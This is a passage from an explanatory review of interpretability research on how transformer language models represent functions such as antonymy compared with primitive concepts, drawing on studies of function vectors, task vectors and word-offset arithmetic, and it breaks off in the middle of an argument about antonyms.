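# Do Transformers Represent Functions Differently from Primitive Concepts? Evidence from Mechanistic Studies

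## Concepts, functions and how a transformer could hold each

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next one. Most large language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, until the predictions are good, and nobody decides in advance what any weight should mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of reverse-engineering trained networks to find the computations inside them.

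Much of this research concerns concepts. When a model processes the word "Paris", its internal state contains a pattern of numbers that represents the city, and researchers can often find that pattern and change it. But to complete "The opposite of hot is" with "cold", a model must represent the operation of giving an opposite as well as the concepts of hot and cold. It is still an open question whether the model represents that operation in the same way as Paris or differently.

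Researchers use the word "concept" for both primitive concepts and functions, which makes the question harder to see. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) uses it for what single words stand for. In *The Transformer Paradigm* (2026), a "transforming concept" is the transformation that turns one internal vector into another. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses "feature" for any concept or relation, and its table of published findings lists both the Golden Gate Bridge and the implementation of addition functions in code. Here, a *primitive concept* is an entity, category or property that a model can represent as a value without applying an operation to anything, such as Paris, blue or hot. A *function* is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as word to antonym, and its *argument*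 is the input it applies to. A relation like "antonym" therefore counts as a function, even where a study calls it a concept, as with the "concept vectors" in a later section.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first converts each token into a vector, using a table stored in its weights. The vector is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A stack of layers then modifies the vector at each position. Finally, an output layer converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as computing something from the vector and adding the result to it, rather than overwriting it. The running total at each position is called the *residual stream*.

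Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token position as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of its $j$-th attention head. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters on which they ran many of their experiments, has 28 layers with 16 heads each. The vector that reaches its output layer is thus a sum of 477 terms: the original token vector, 28 MLP outputs and 448 head outputs. This does not make the model linear, since each term depends on the total that came before it. But it does mean that a researcher can take one term out, or put in a term from somewhere else, and let the later layers run on the altered total.

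An *attention head* moves information between positions. It scores the current and earlier positions, averages vectors computed from them, weighted by those scores, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. One set of parameters determines which positions the head reads from, and another determines what it copies and how it transforms the copy. In "The opposite of hot is", the stream at "is" starts with no information about temperature, so some head has to bring it over from "hot". Each head works in a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so many heads can write to the same stream without interfering with one another.

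An *MLP layer* acts on the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the results through a nonlinear function and multiplies them by a second matrix. The nonlinearity matters for functions because it lets the layer respond to "opposite" and "hot" together in a way that differs from the sum of its responses to each alone. MLPs have been harder to understand than attention heads, so Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis. Todd and colleagues searched only attention heads, reasoning that these are the components that carry information from the examples in a prompt to the position where the model produces its answer.

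### Concepts as directions

A direction in the residual stream is a fixed proportion among its numbers. The claim that networks represent concepts as directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis, and its best-known illustration comes from word vectors older than the transformer: the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is roughly the difference between those for "man" and "woman". One fixed vector, added to "king", then gives something close to "queen". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, put the hypothesis in a general form. A state $h$ encodes a set of concepts, each concept has a vector $c_i$, and

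$$h = \sum_i c_i$$

In this picture, the state at the word "hot" might be the sum of a vector for high temperature, one for adjectives and one for English. A researcher can estimate how strongly the state represents high temperature by measuring how far it extends in the direction of the high-temperature vector.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this picture, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers they use in two-digit addition in a spiral, which counts against the strong version. The weak version has a great deal of support, but finding a direction depends on looking for the right concept. In a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers trained to distinguish black stones from white ones using the model's internal state reached only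 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while classifiers for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 per cent. Similarly, a search for a function as a direction could fail because it looked for the wrong concept.

A plain sum also loses order. The sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 contain the same numbers, so as sums of number vectors they are identical, as Zhang and McCoy point out. Functions run into this at once, since "subtract 2 from 7" and "subtract 7 from 2" have the same ingredients. Their alternative binds each content vector, or filler, to a vector for the part it plays, or role, by taking the outer product of the two, and then adds up the products:

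$$h = \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

If the role vectors are linearly independent, a linear operation recovers the filler of any given role. Zhang and McCoy fitted linearly transformed sums of this kind to the states of three large language models at the end of simple subject-verb-object sentences. The fit accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variance in each model, which is respectable but leaves a good deal unexplained, and all the sentences followed one template.

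A word's vector also shifts with context. Hu and colleagues placed about 1,000 words in prompts that bring out different aspects of them (category, sensory properties, feelings and so on) and measured how far and in which direction each word's vector moved from its position in a neutral prompt. Across 23 models, no single direction accounted for more than about 15 per cent of the variance in these movements. A direction for "hot" is therefore something like an average over contexts. When comparing functions with primitive concepts, it would be a mistake to expect functions to be represented more consistently than the concepts are.

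### How researchers test what a vector does

Studies throughout the evidence use *in-context learning*, in which a model performs a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given "big → small, fast → slow, hot →", a capable model continues with "cold". The prompt doesn't name the task, so whatever the model holds about antonyms at that moment must come from the examples and its training.

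*Activation patching* replaces an activation inside a model with one from another run to see whether the model's output changes. Todd and colleagues shuffled the answers in prompts made of antonym pairs, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. They then ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced a single attention head's output with its average output on intact antonym prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. If the increase is large, that head's output carries something about the task that the model can use.

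The *logit lens* turns an intermediate vector into words by passing it directly through the model's own output layer, skipping the remaining layers. When GPT-2 processes the fragment "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens shows "oreceptor" as the leading continuation at intermediate layers and "oregressive" at later ones. Because the lens shows only what the output layer can decode, a vector that looks like nonsense through it may still contain information that other layers can use.

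*Steering* adds a vector to the residual stream to change what the model does. In Claude 3 Sonnet, amplifying a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge makes the model write more about the bridge. Like patching, steering is a causal test, but it is an imprecise one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists several ways real models depart from the ideal of one clean direction per feature: directions change across layers and languages, their effect can level off as the vector grows, and they are seldom fully independent of one another.

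### Functions as data

The question of whether a function can be treated like any other object is older than neural networks. In the 1930s Alonzo Church developed the lambda calculus, a formal language in which functions can take other functions as inputs and return them as outputs. Bau (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, a short post announcing the paper by Todd and colleagues, writes that functions that can treat functions as data are powerful enough to express even unsolvable problems. Programming languages differ in how freely they let programmers use functions as data. In the 1960s Christopher Strachey called procedures in ALGOL second-class objects because they could only be called or passed to another procedure, while a number could also be assigned to a variable. In a language where functions are first-class, a programmer can write `f = opposite`, pass `f` around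 and apply it to "hot" later.

In such a program, the variable `f` usually contains a reference, a small value that identifies where the code is, rather than the code itself. Todd and colleagues have this arrangement in mind when they argue that language models develop a rudimentary form of function references. In the same terms, Bau asks more generally whether networks, which learn to represent many concepts as data, also learn to treat functions as data.

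Applying this to a transformer requires knowing which parts of the network correspond to which parts of a program. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022), an informal essay, compares the weights to the compiled program, the activations to its memory, and directions in activation space to its variables. In this analogy, a primitive concept in the residual stream is the value of a variable. A function might exist only in the weights, as part of the program, or it might also have a variable.

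The analogy is limited because whether something is primitive depends on its role in a given system. In the pure lambda calculus, for example, everything is a function, and the number two is the function that applies another function twice. Whether a transformer distinguishes primitives such as Paris from functions such as "capital of" in the same way an English speaker would is an empirical question.

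### Three ways in which functions might differ

A transformer may differ in where it holds concepts and functions. Its weights are the same for every prompt, while its activations exist only as it processes a particular one. The concept "hot" has a place in both, since the weights contain a vector for the token and the activations contain a related vector whenever the word appears. The function "opposite of" must also have some place in the weights for the model to produce "cold" from "hot". The forum post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* describes a candidate. It examines attention heads in 13 models whose weights favour a word's opposite, and finds that the strongest eigenvalues of the matrices governing what these heads copy are mostly negative. A negative eigenvalue reverses a direction, so if temperature lay along such a direction, the head would turn "hot"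 into "cold". The post also notes that such a head might never attend to the relevant word in practice. Even a complete account of these weights would not show whether, while the model is giving an opposite, some activation represents "opposite of" separately from "hot" and "cold".

If such an activation exists, it could still differ in form from "hot". It might be a value that later layers read, such as a shift along the temperature axis that moves the state most of the way from "hot" to "cold" when added. Or it might be a signal that starts a computation. In that case, the weights of later layers produce "cold", and the vector itself encodes nothing about coldness, just as a memory address contains none of the code stored there. Bau distinguishes between these two cases, linear steps in representation space and vectors that "trigger complex calculations".

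But primitive concepts trigger computations too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their method approximates the model with a more readable replacement whose units, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Texas is a clear case of a primitive concept, yet its representation starts a lookup. Changing either "capital" or "Texas" can change the answer, so inputs and outputs alone do not show which of the two, if either, is the function. Evidence for that has to come from the mechanism.

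The last difference is in how the two are used, with "hot" serving as the argument and "opposite of" as the operator. Lindsey and colleagues studied the two roles separately in prompts that asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found features for size in early layers at the word "small", and features for antonyms in middle layers at the final token. Replacing the size features with heat features from a prompt about "hot" made the model give the opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features made it give a synonym of "small" instead. The operation and its argument therefore occupy different positions and depths, and either can be changed without changing the other.

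These results are mixed evidence on whether transformers represent functions differently from concepts. The same tool found both the antonym features and the size features, and the same kind of intervention worked on both, which suggests that they are alike. Yet the antonym features seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, a path the method cannot trace, while the size features supply the content on which the operation acts. The experiment also has weaknesses. To get synonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to drive the synonym features at six times their natural activation, with the switch occurring at around four times, and they report that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

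A function can also be mentioned without being applied. In the sentence "The word antonym has seven letters", "antonym" is the topic, and no word is being replaced with its opposite. A program with first-class functions would use the same object whether it was applying the function or passing it as an argument. Nothing said so far determines whether a transformer uses the same vector for both roles, two related vectors, or two unrelated ones.

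### The main possible answers

The simplest answer is that functions are ordinary directions. "Opposite of" would then be another term in the sum, like "hot", and every method that works on primitive concepts should also work on it. Researchers should be able to find it, read it and add it to another state with roughly the same success and the same failures. Functions would still act as operators, but the model would store them the same way it stores primitive concepts.

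A second view is that functions are references that trigger stored procedures. The residual stream contains a vector for "opposite of", while the weights store which words are opposites. Todd and colleagues build function vectors from the outputs of a few attention heads and interpret them this way. The view predicts that such a vector can make the model give opposites in an unrelated prompt, provided that enough layers remain to carry out the procedure, and that decoding the vector into words will not recover the mapping.

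Another possibility is that functions are not stored as objects and exist only as circuits, meaning paths through particular heads and MLP layers that a prompt activates. The definition in *The Transformer Paradigm* is close to this, since it equates the transforming concept with the transformation itself, not with the matrix or vector that specifies it. A vector that seemed to carry "opposite of" would then be only part of a process spread over many components. Moving it to another prompt should work poorly, or work only where most of that process would have run anyway.

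One model could represent different functions in different ways. In a study cited by Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues examined GPT-J and OLMo 7B and found linear representations for relations whose two terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital. They found none for relations whose terms rarely occur together, such as company and chief executive.

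## Inserting a function into a running model

If a model represents "opposite of" somewhere in its activations while it completes a list of antonyms, copying those activations into another run should make it produce opposites there too. Todd and colleagues began with a crude version of this test. They ran GPT-J on prompts made of antonym pairs and averaged the residual stream at the last token after layer 12. Then they added that average at the same layer while the model processed a new word with no examples. GPT-J gave the correct antonym 24.3 per cent of the time. A single word doesn't indicate that the task is to produce its opposite, so even this modest score suggests that the average carries some information about the task.

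The residual stream at one position also carries much information unrelated to antonyms, such as the layout of the prompt. The function vector is an attempt to isolate the part that carries the task.

### Building the vector

A prompt for a task $t$ consists of $N$ example pairs followed by a query $x_q$, whose correct answer $y_q$ is missing:

$$p = [(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_N, y_N), x_q]$$

Todd and colleagues put ten example pairs in each prompt. For antonyms, they drew on 2,398 pairs in which both words are single tokens. A prompt might begin "big → small, fast → slow", continue to ten pairs and end with "hot →", where $y_q$ is "cold". (Their prompts mark inputs and outputs with Q and A instead of arrows.) They kept only prompts on which the model ranked the correct answer first, because they wanted to record the model while it was performing the task.

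Next they computed the mean output of each attention head at the last token over a set $P_t$ of 100 such prompts:

$$\bar{a}^t_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The prompts use different examples and queries, so the parts of a head's output that depend on particular words tend to average out. The remainder reflects what the prompts have in common, including their format as well as the task.

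To find out which heads matter, Todd and colleagues ran their patching test on every head in turn. In a corrupted prompt $\tilde{p}$, with shuffled answers as in "big → slow, fast → dark", the query is still "hot" and "cold" still counts as correct. A head's causal indirect effect is the probability of the correct answer with that head's mean output patched in, minus the probability without it:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^t_{\ell j})[y_q] - f(\tilde{p})[y_q]$$

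Here $f(\tilde{p})[y_q]$ is the probability the model assigns to $y_q$. If GPT-J gave "cold" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the effect would be 0.06. A head that only tracks the layout of the prompt produces much the same output in both runs, so it should score near zero.

Averaging over corrupted prompts and over tasks gives each head one score, the average indirect effect:

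$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \mathbb{E}_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{P}_t}\big[\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p})\big]\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for a plain average, $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of tasks and $\tilde{P}_t$ for the corrupted prompts of task $t$. For GPT-J, $\mathcal{T}$ contained 18 tasks with 25 corrupted prompts each, so testing all 448 heads took about 200,000 patched runs. Any single head has a small effect, and even the strongest one in GPT-J raised the probability of the correct answer by only about five percentage points on average.

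The function vector for a task is the sum of the mean outputs of the top-scoring heads, the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t_{\ell j}$$

Todd and colleagues used ten heads in GPT-J, because the benefit of adding more levelled off there for most tasks. They used more in larger models, up to 100 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is only about 2 per cent of its heads. In GPT-J, every task's vector is a sum over the same ten heads, so the antonym vector and the country-to-capital vector differ only in what those heads output, on average, during each task. In the programming analogy, the ten heads resemble a variable, and the antonym vector is its value during the antonym task.

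To use the vector, one adds it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, after one chosen layer:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + v_t$$

Todd and colleagues usually inserted the function at a layer about a third of the way through the model, which is layer 9 in GPT-J. This is slightly odd because some of the ten heads sit in later layers, so their outputs arrive early. The justification is that nearby layers share roughly the same vector space. Todd and colleagues checked this choice by also adding each head's mean output at its own layer. On GPT-J this worked about as well for most of the tasks they tried, so the result doesn't seem to depend on adding everything at one layer.

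### How well the insertion works

The main results cover six tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating from English to French, forming the past tense and forming the plural. Todd and colleagues added the vectors in two settings, one with ten shuffled examples before the query and one with the query alone. They counted an answer as correct if the model's top-ranked next token was the first token of the expected word.

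| Model | Shuffled examples | Query alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with layer average | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J with function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX with function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 with function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

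The scores on shuffled examples are high even without any insertion, because the examples still reveal what kind of answer is expected. For example, a list of countries paired with the wrong capitals still shows that the answers are capitals. The query alone is a harder test. The layer average, built as in the first experiment, helps a great deal with shuffled examples but hardly at all with the query alone. The function vector works in both settings.

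These percentages count only queries that the model had already answered correctly when given ten intact examples. With the vector, GPT-J therefore answered 57.5 per cent of those queries correctly, not 57.5 per cent of all queries. This filter makes sense if the aim is to measure how much of the model's in-context ability the vector carries. When Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J test without the filter, performance dropped only slightly on a few tasks.

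Scores also varied widely between tasks. In another experiment on the same six tasks, GPT-J's scores with the query alone ranged from 19.7 per cent for the past tense to 83.2 per cent for capitals, with antonyms at 48.2 per cent. On 34 other tasks, which included picking the first item or the only fruit out of a list, the averages were 46.1 per cent for GPT-J and 74.2 per cent for Llama 2. The vector had almost no effect in GPT-J on a few tasks, including naming an athlete's sport, judging the sentiment of film reviews and giving synonyms. The synonym result is puzzling because the synonym and antonym pairs come from the same source and the prompts have the same form. The method gives no way to predict which tasks will fail.

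### Other formats and ordinary sentences

A vector built from prompts in one format might work only in that format. Todd and colleagues tested this by adding GPT-J's vectors to prompts in 20 other templates, with different labels and separators. When the prompt contained only the query, accuracy averaged 40.0 per cent with the vector and 6.2 per cent without it. The effect is real, but it varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly 17 points.

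They also tried ordinary sentences, with a somewhat looser test. They added the vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token generated after it, and counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared within five tokens. The antonym vector raised GPT-J's score from 0.3 to 67.7 per cent on "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", and from 2.7 to 46.0 per cent on a longer sentence about looking a word up in a dictionary. For example, the altered model gave "finite" as the meaning of "limitless" in the first sentence and "divorce" as the definition of "marriage" in the second.

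In one sentence, "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the antonym vector raised the share of antonyms from 2.4 to 52.7 per cent. For "injure", GPT-J answered "heal". The sentence called for a synonym, so the vector was not strengthening a task the sentence already implied. The same vector also produced a different word for each query, as a function should, whereas amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge direction makes a model write about that bridge whatever the prompt.

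Other vectors had less specific effects. The English-to-French vector sometimes made GPT-J translate the word and then continue in French, although the examples showed only single words. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captured more than the original task. One possibility is that it contains something like the primitive concept "French" as well as the operation of translating. If so, a function vector may be a mixture, and a successful test does not show which part produced the result.

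### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a close relative of the function vector by another method. As Todd and colleagues note on their project page, the two preprints appeared on the same day. Hendel and colleagues started from a hypothesis about in-context learning as a whole. Let $S$ be the examples, $x$ the query and $T$ the transformer. They proposed that

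$$T([S, x]) = f(x; \mathcal{A}(S))$$

In this formula, $\mathcal{A}$ (unrelated to the set of heads above) is a learning step that compresses the examples into one vector $\theta$, the task vector, without using the query. The function $f$ then applies $\theta$ to the query without using the examples again. The architecture doesn't guarantee this split, since every layer can attend to both the examples and the query.

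Hendel and colleagues therefore separated the examples from the query and measured how much performance dropped. They gave the model a list of examples followed by an irrelevant query, such as "plum", and recorded the whole residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$ as the task vector, $\theta$. In a separate run, they gave the model only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the residual stream at that arrow with $\theta$ after the same layer. The remaining layers had access to the query and the task vector but not the examples. The researchers used an irrelevant query because the more obvious solution, blocking the model's attention to the real one, worked poorly.

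Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven models: three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J. The procedure, applied at the layer that worked best on separate data, kept around 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy the models reached with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a task vector, accuracy was only 10 to 20 per cent. The vectors were also fairly stable across different examples and dummy queries. When the researchers varied these to make 50 vectors for each task in the smallest LLaMA, vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks.

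These numbers can't be used to rank the two methods because the tasks, layers and scoring rules differ. The methods also insert different things. A task vector is the entire state at one position, so it includes the format and any traces of "plum", and it replaces the existing state. A function vector is a sum of averages from a few heads and is added to the existing state. The layer average that did so poorly with the query alone has similar contents to a task vector, but Todd and colleagues added it to the state instead of replacing the state with it, which may partly explain why it did worse.

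### From a cause to a representation

Both experiments show that a single vector, inserted at one position and one layer, can make a model perform a task that its prompt does not demonstrate. This is a stronger result than finding a pattern that merely accompanies the task. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) show the difference in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*. They trained linear classifiers to identify which of 14 tasks a model was performing from its state at a single token, and the classifiers succeeded at tokens throughout the prompt. But when they copied those states into a prompt without examples, the task transferred reliably from only a few positions, above all the colon just before the answer. The classifiers alone would have suggested that the model represents the task everywhere, even though the states at most positions had little effect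 when copied.

A successful insertion doesn't show what the vector contains. The model still uses all of its weights after the insertion, and those weights may be what turns "hot" into "cold". That would fit Todd and colleagues' view of function vectors as references, but the insertion scores would look the same if the vector carried part of the procedure itself. Todd and colleagues base their case on further evidence, from decoding the vectors into words and from adding them at late layers.

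Insertion also does not show that the model normally relies on the task vector. In an ordinary prompt, the last token can attend to the examples in every layer, so the model might use them directly. Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving a model examples of one task and inserting the task vector of another, leaving the examples in place. With examples of giving the next letter of the alphabet and a vector from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised in 77 per cent of cases. It followed the vector in 78 per cent of cases with examples of taking the last item in a list and a vector for taking the first, and in 95 per cent with past-tense examples and a vector for the "-ing" form. The examples were still available to the later layers, which evidently made little use of them. This is good evidence that the model relies mainly on the task vector in simple tasks, though it covers only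 three pairs of tasks.

Todd and colleagues patched one head at a time, so they could have missed heads that affect the answer only in combination. A function vector is therefore one sufficient cause of the answer, and there may be others that their search did not find.

### Newer and larger models

The scores above come from GPT-J (2021) and Llama 2 (2023), which are several generations behind current models, but the basic effect has held up in later families. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) repeated the extraction from examples on 12 models, including Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, using 50 of the original tasks. Li and colleagues reproduced Hendel and colleagues' task vectors on Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters and on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion.

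Li and colleagues also varied the number of examples from none to 32. For 12 of their 14 simple tasks, vectors taken after more examples worked better, roughly matching the model's own improvement, so a single state could accumulate evidence from the whole list. The two exceptions required the model to count the colours or the fruits among three words. Models learned to do this from the examples, but even after 32 examples the task vector recovered less than half of the model's accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires tracking a running state, and that the model either does not condense this state into one vector or cannot restart it from one.

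*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector has formed if inserting it raises performance above that of the bare query and close to that of in-context learning. Llama 2's function vectors come fairly close to meeting this criterion, since with them the model answers 83.8 per cent of the queries it could answer with examples. GPT-J's, at 57.5 per cent, easily beat the bare query but fall well short of in-context learning, and the counting vectors fail the criterion.

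Later variants try to close the gap by pooling states from several layers and positions, according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025). If pooling helps, a single state at one position was missing some of the relevant information. The same paper says it is still poorly understood how task vectors emerge and encode a task. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the approach to vision-language systems such as Flamingo, which process images as well as words. All of the language models in these insertion experiments have 70 billion parameters or fewer, and most have far fewer. The tasks are also short and simple, so it is unclear how far the results extend to the largest models or to the longer work people now give them.

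### Instructions and examples

All the vectors so far came from prompts containing examples. A user can also request the same function with an instruction, such as "give the opposite of this word". If the model stored "opposite of" as one object, as a program has one function called `opposite`, extracting it from either kind of prompt should give much the same vector.

Davidson and colleagues tested this by adapting the extraction to written instructions. They had a large Llama model write many instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. In place of the shuffled examples, they used prompts of similar length with no information about the task, made from random tokens, fragments of Wikipedia articles or instructions for other tasks. The rest of the procedure stayed the same, with the top 20 heads forming the vector. In the best models, adding an instruction vector to a bare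 query raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50. This did not fully match having the instructions themselves in the prompt, with which the two instruction-tuned Llama models at the centre of the study scored about 83 and 85 per cent.

The vectors for instructions and examples came mostly from different attention heads. Their top 20 heads had seven in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion ones. This is still far more overlap than chance would produce, since two random selections of 20 from the smaller models' 672 heads or the larger models' 1,024 would share fewer than one on average. In the four main models, the top 20 heads for examples had average causal scores about two to five times as high as those for instructions, which suggests that the model spreads an instruction over more components.

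Davidson and colleagues then took the heads identified with one method and built vectors from their outputs under the other. Vectors built from the instruction heads' outputs during examples generally lost less accuracy than vectors built from the example heads' outputs during instructions. The instruction heads thus seem to play a minor part in learning from examples, and the example heads a smaller part in following instructions.

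Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone. This suggests that they carry different information about the task, but the evidence is weakened by a control in which adding the same vector twice worked about as well for some models. Davidson and colleagues accept that part of the benefit comes from a stronger push in the same direction, but do not determine how large that part is.

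Instruction vectors depend more on post-training than example vectors do. In the OLMo 2 family, where Davidson and colleagues could compare successive training stages, vectors from examples worked in the base model and in every later version. Vectors from instructions were weaker in the base model and improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimisation, two stages that train a model to respond to requests. Yet when the researchers inserted instruction vectors from fully trained models into the corresponding base models, three of the base models performed nearly as well as the trained versions. The Llama 3.2 base models showed little benefit or a slight loss. Where the transfer worked, the base model could already carry out the function when given the vector, even though it was poor at producing such a vector from an instruction. This fits the view of functions as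 references, in which forming the reference and running the procedure are separate abilities.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples do not produce a common task representation through function vectors, though they say they cannot rule out one that their method missed. The two sets of heads might lead separately to a shared state later in the model. In the heads that both methods selected, the outputs for instructions and examples did become more alike in later layers. Two vectors for one function would not by themselves distinguish functions from primitive concepts, since the vector for "hot" also changes with the surrounding prompt.

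## Is a function vector more than a shift between words?

The insertion experiments don't show what a function vector does once it is in the residual stream. The simplest possibility is that it acts as a *word offset*, a fixed step between word vectors like the one from "king" to "queen". The country-to-capital vector would then be the typical step from a country to its capital, and adding it to the vector for "Poland" would give a vector close to the one for "Warsaw". The later layers would only have to decode the result. If every function vector worked like this, functions would be directions like primitive concepts, and we wouldn't need to describe them as references to stored procedures.

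### Word arithmetic in late layers

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) provide the best evidence for the simpler account in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They applied the logit lens after every layer of six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. The main tasks were naming the capitals of 248 countries and territories, capitalising colour words, and putting 1,567 verbs into the past tense. Each prompt contained one worked example.

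Their clearest case is GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers, answering "What is the capital of Poland?" The first dozen layers decode to nonsense. From layer 15 to layer 18 the top word is "Poland", and at layer 19 it switches abruptly to "Warsaw" and stays there. The model first brings the argument into the final position, then replaces it with the answer. On average, most of the models showed the same sequence on all three tasks, with the switch about two thirds of the way through, even though the models differ greatly in depth.

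An MLP layer usually makes the switch. In the Poland example, the MLP at layer 19 adds its output to a state that decodes as "Poland", and the sum decodes as "Warsaw". Merullo and colleagues recorded such outputs and inserted them into unrelated text such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", where the model was about to repeat "China". When they replaced the outputs of the MLPs in the last six layers with the recorded vector, "Beijing" became the top prediction. Across all countries, the correct capital moved from about 10th place to about 3rd on average and came first in 21.3 per cent of cases. Vectors for capitalising put the right word first in 53.5 per cent of cases, and those for the past tense did so in 7.8 per cent. These scores are modest, and for 37 per cent of countries the intervention had no real effect. But each vector came from a single prompt, and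 nothing in the nonsense strings indicated the task.

Two other results look even more like arithmetic. Subtracting the capitalising vector turned capitals into lower case. A shift between words should be reversible in this way, but there is no obvious reason why subtracting a reference to a procedure should run the inverse procedure. The fixed vector could also replace most of what several nonlinear layers contributed to the capitalising task. Removing the top third of GPT-2 Medium's MLPs cut accuracy from 41 to 4.5 per cent, and putting the vector in their place raised it to 29.5 per cent.

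The MLPs matter mainly when the answer is missing from the prompt. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 MLPs from BLOOM and tested it on the colour task. Accuracy fell by 73 points, to 1 per cent, when the model had to turn "brown" into "Brown", but by only 17 points when it could copy "brown" unchanged.

However, the mechanism did not appear in tasks where several inputs share an output, such as giving a person's nationality or a country's official language. GPT-2 Medium answered over 70 per cent of those questions correctly, so it must have another way of computing these functions. The mechanism was also mostly absent from the plural task, although each noun has its own plural. In GPT-J, the vector for capitalising words worked well, but the vectors for capital cities and the past tense had only weak effects.

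A fixed vector that takes each country to its capital implements a function, even though it is also an offset. It is therefore reasonable for Pavlick (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Structure in Large Language Models*, a talk covering the same experiments, to present the results as a case of inferring and applying an abstract function rather than idiomatic word association. The disagreement is over whether the vector contains the mapping or only refers to one in the weights.

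### Why no offset can give opposites

Todd and colleagues argue that function vectors are not offsets, and their neatest argument uses antonyms. Suppose that some fixed vector $v$ turned every word into its opposite. If $w$ is the vector for "hot" and $w'$ the vector for "cold", it would have to work in both directions:

$$w + v = w' \qquad \text{and} \qquad w' + v = w$$

Substituting one equation into the other gives $w + 2v = w$, so $v = 0$ and "hot" and "cold" would have the same vector. Yet a single antonym function vector makes GPT-J produce opposites in both directions, so the function vector must do something other than shift one word's vector onto another's.

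The same reasoning applies to any function that returns to its starting point when repeated. Seven steps of "next day" lead from Monday back to Monday, so an offset $v$ for "next day" would have to satisfy $7v = 0$. Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors for "next item" and "previous item" from lists of days, months, letters and numbers. With the "next" vector, GPT-J answered "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a". With the "previous" vector, it answered "January" with "December". Without either vector, it usually repeated the query at these boundaries.

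One might object that the equations are too strict, because a model only has to rank the right word first and does not need to reach its vector exactly. The argument can be extended to cover this, though Todd and colleagues do not do so. Suppose that one adds $v$ just before the output layer, and ignore the normalisation that happens there. Let $s_{\text{hot}}$ and $s_{\text{cold}}$ be the model's states for the two queries, and let $d$ be the output layer's vector for "cold" minus its vector for "hot", so that $d \cdot s$ is positive when a state favours "cold". To reverse both words, $v$ would have to satisfy

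$$d \cdot (s_{\text{hot}} + v) > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad d \cdot (s_{\text{cold}} + v) < 0$$

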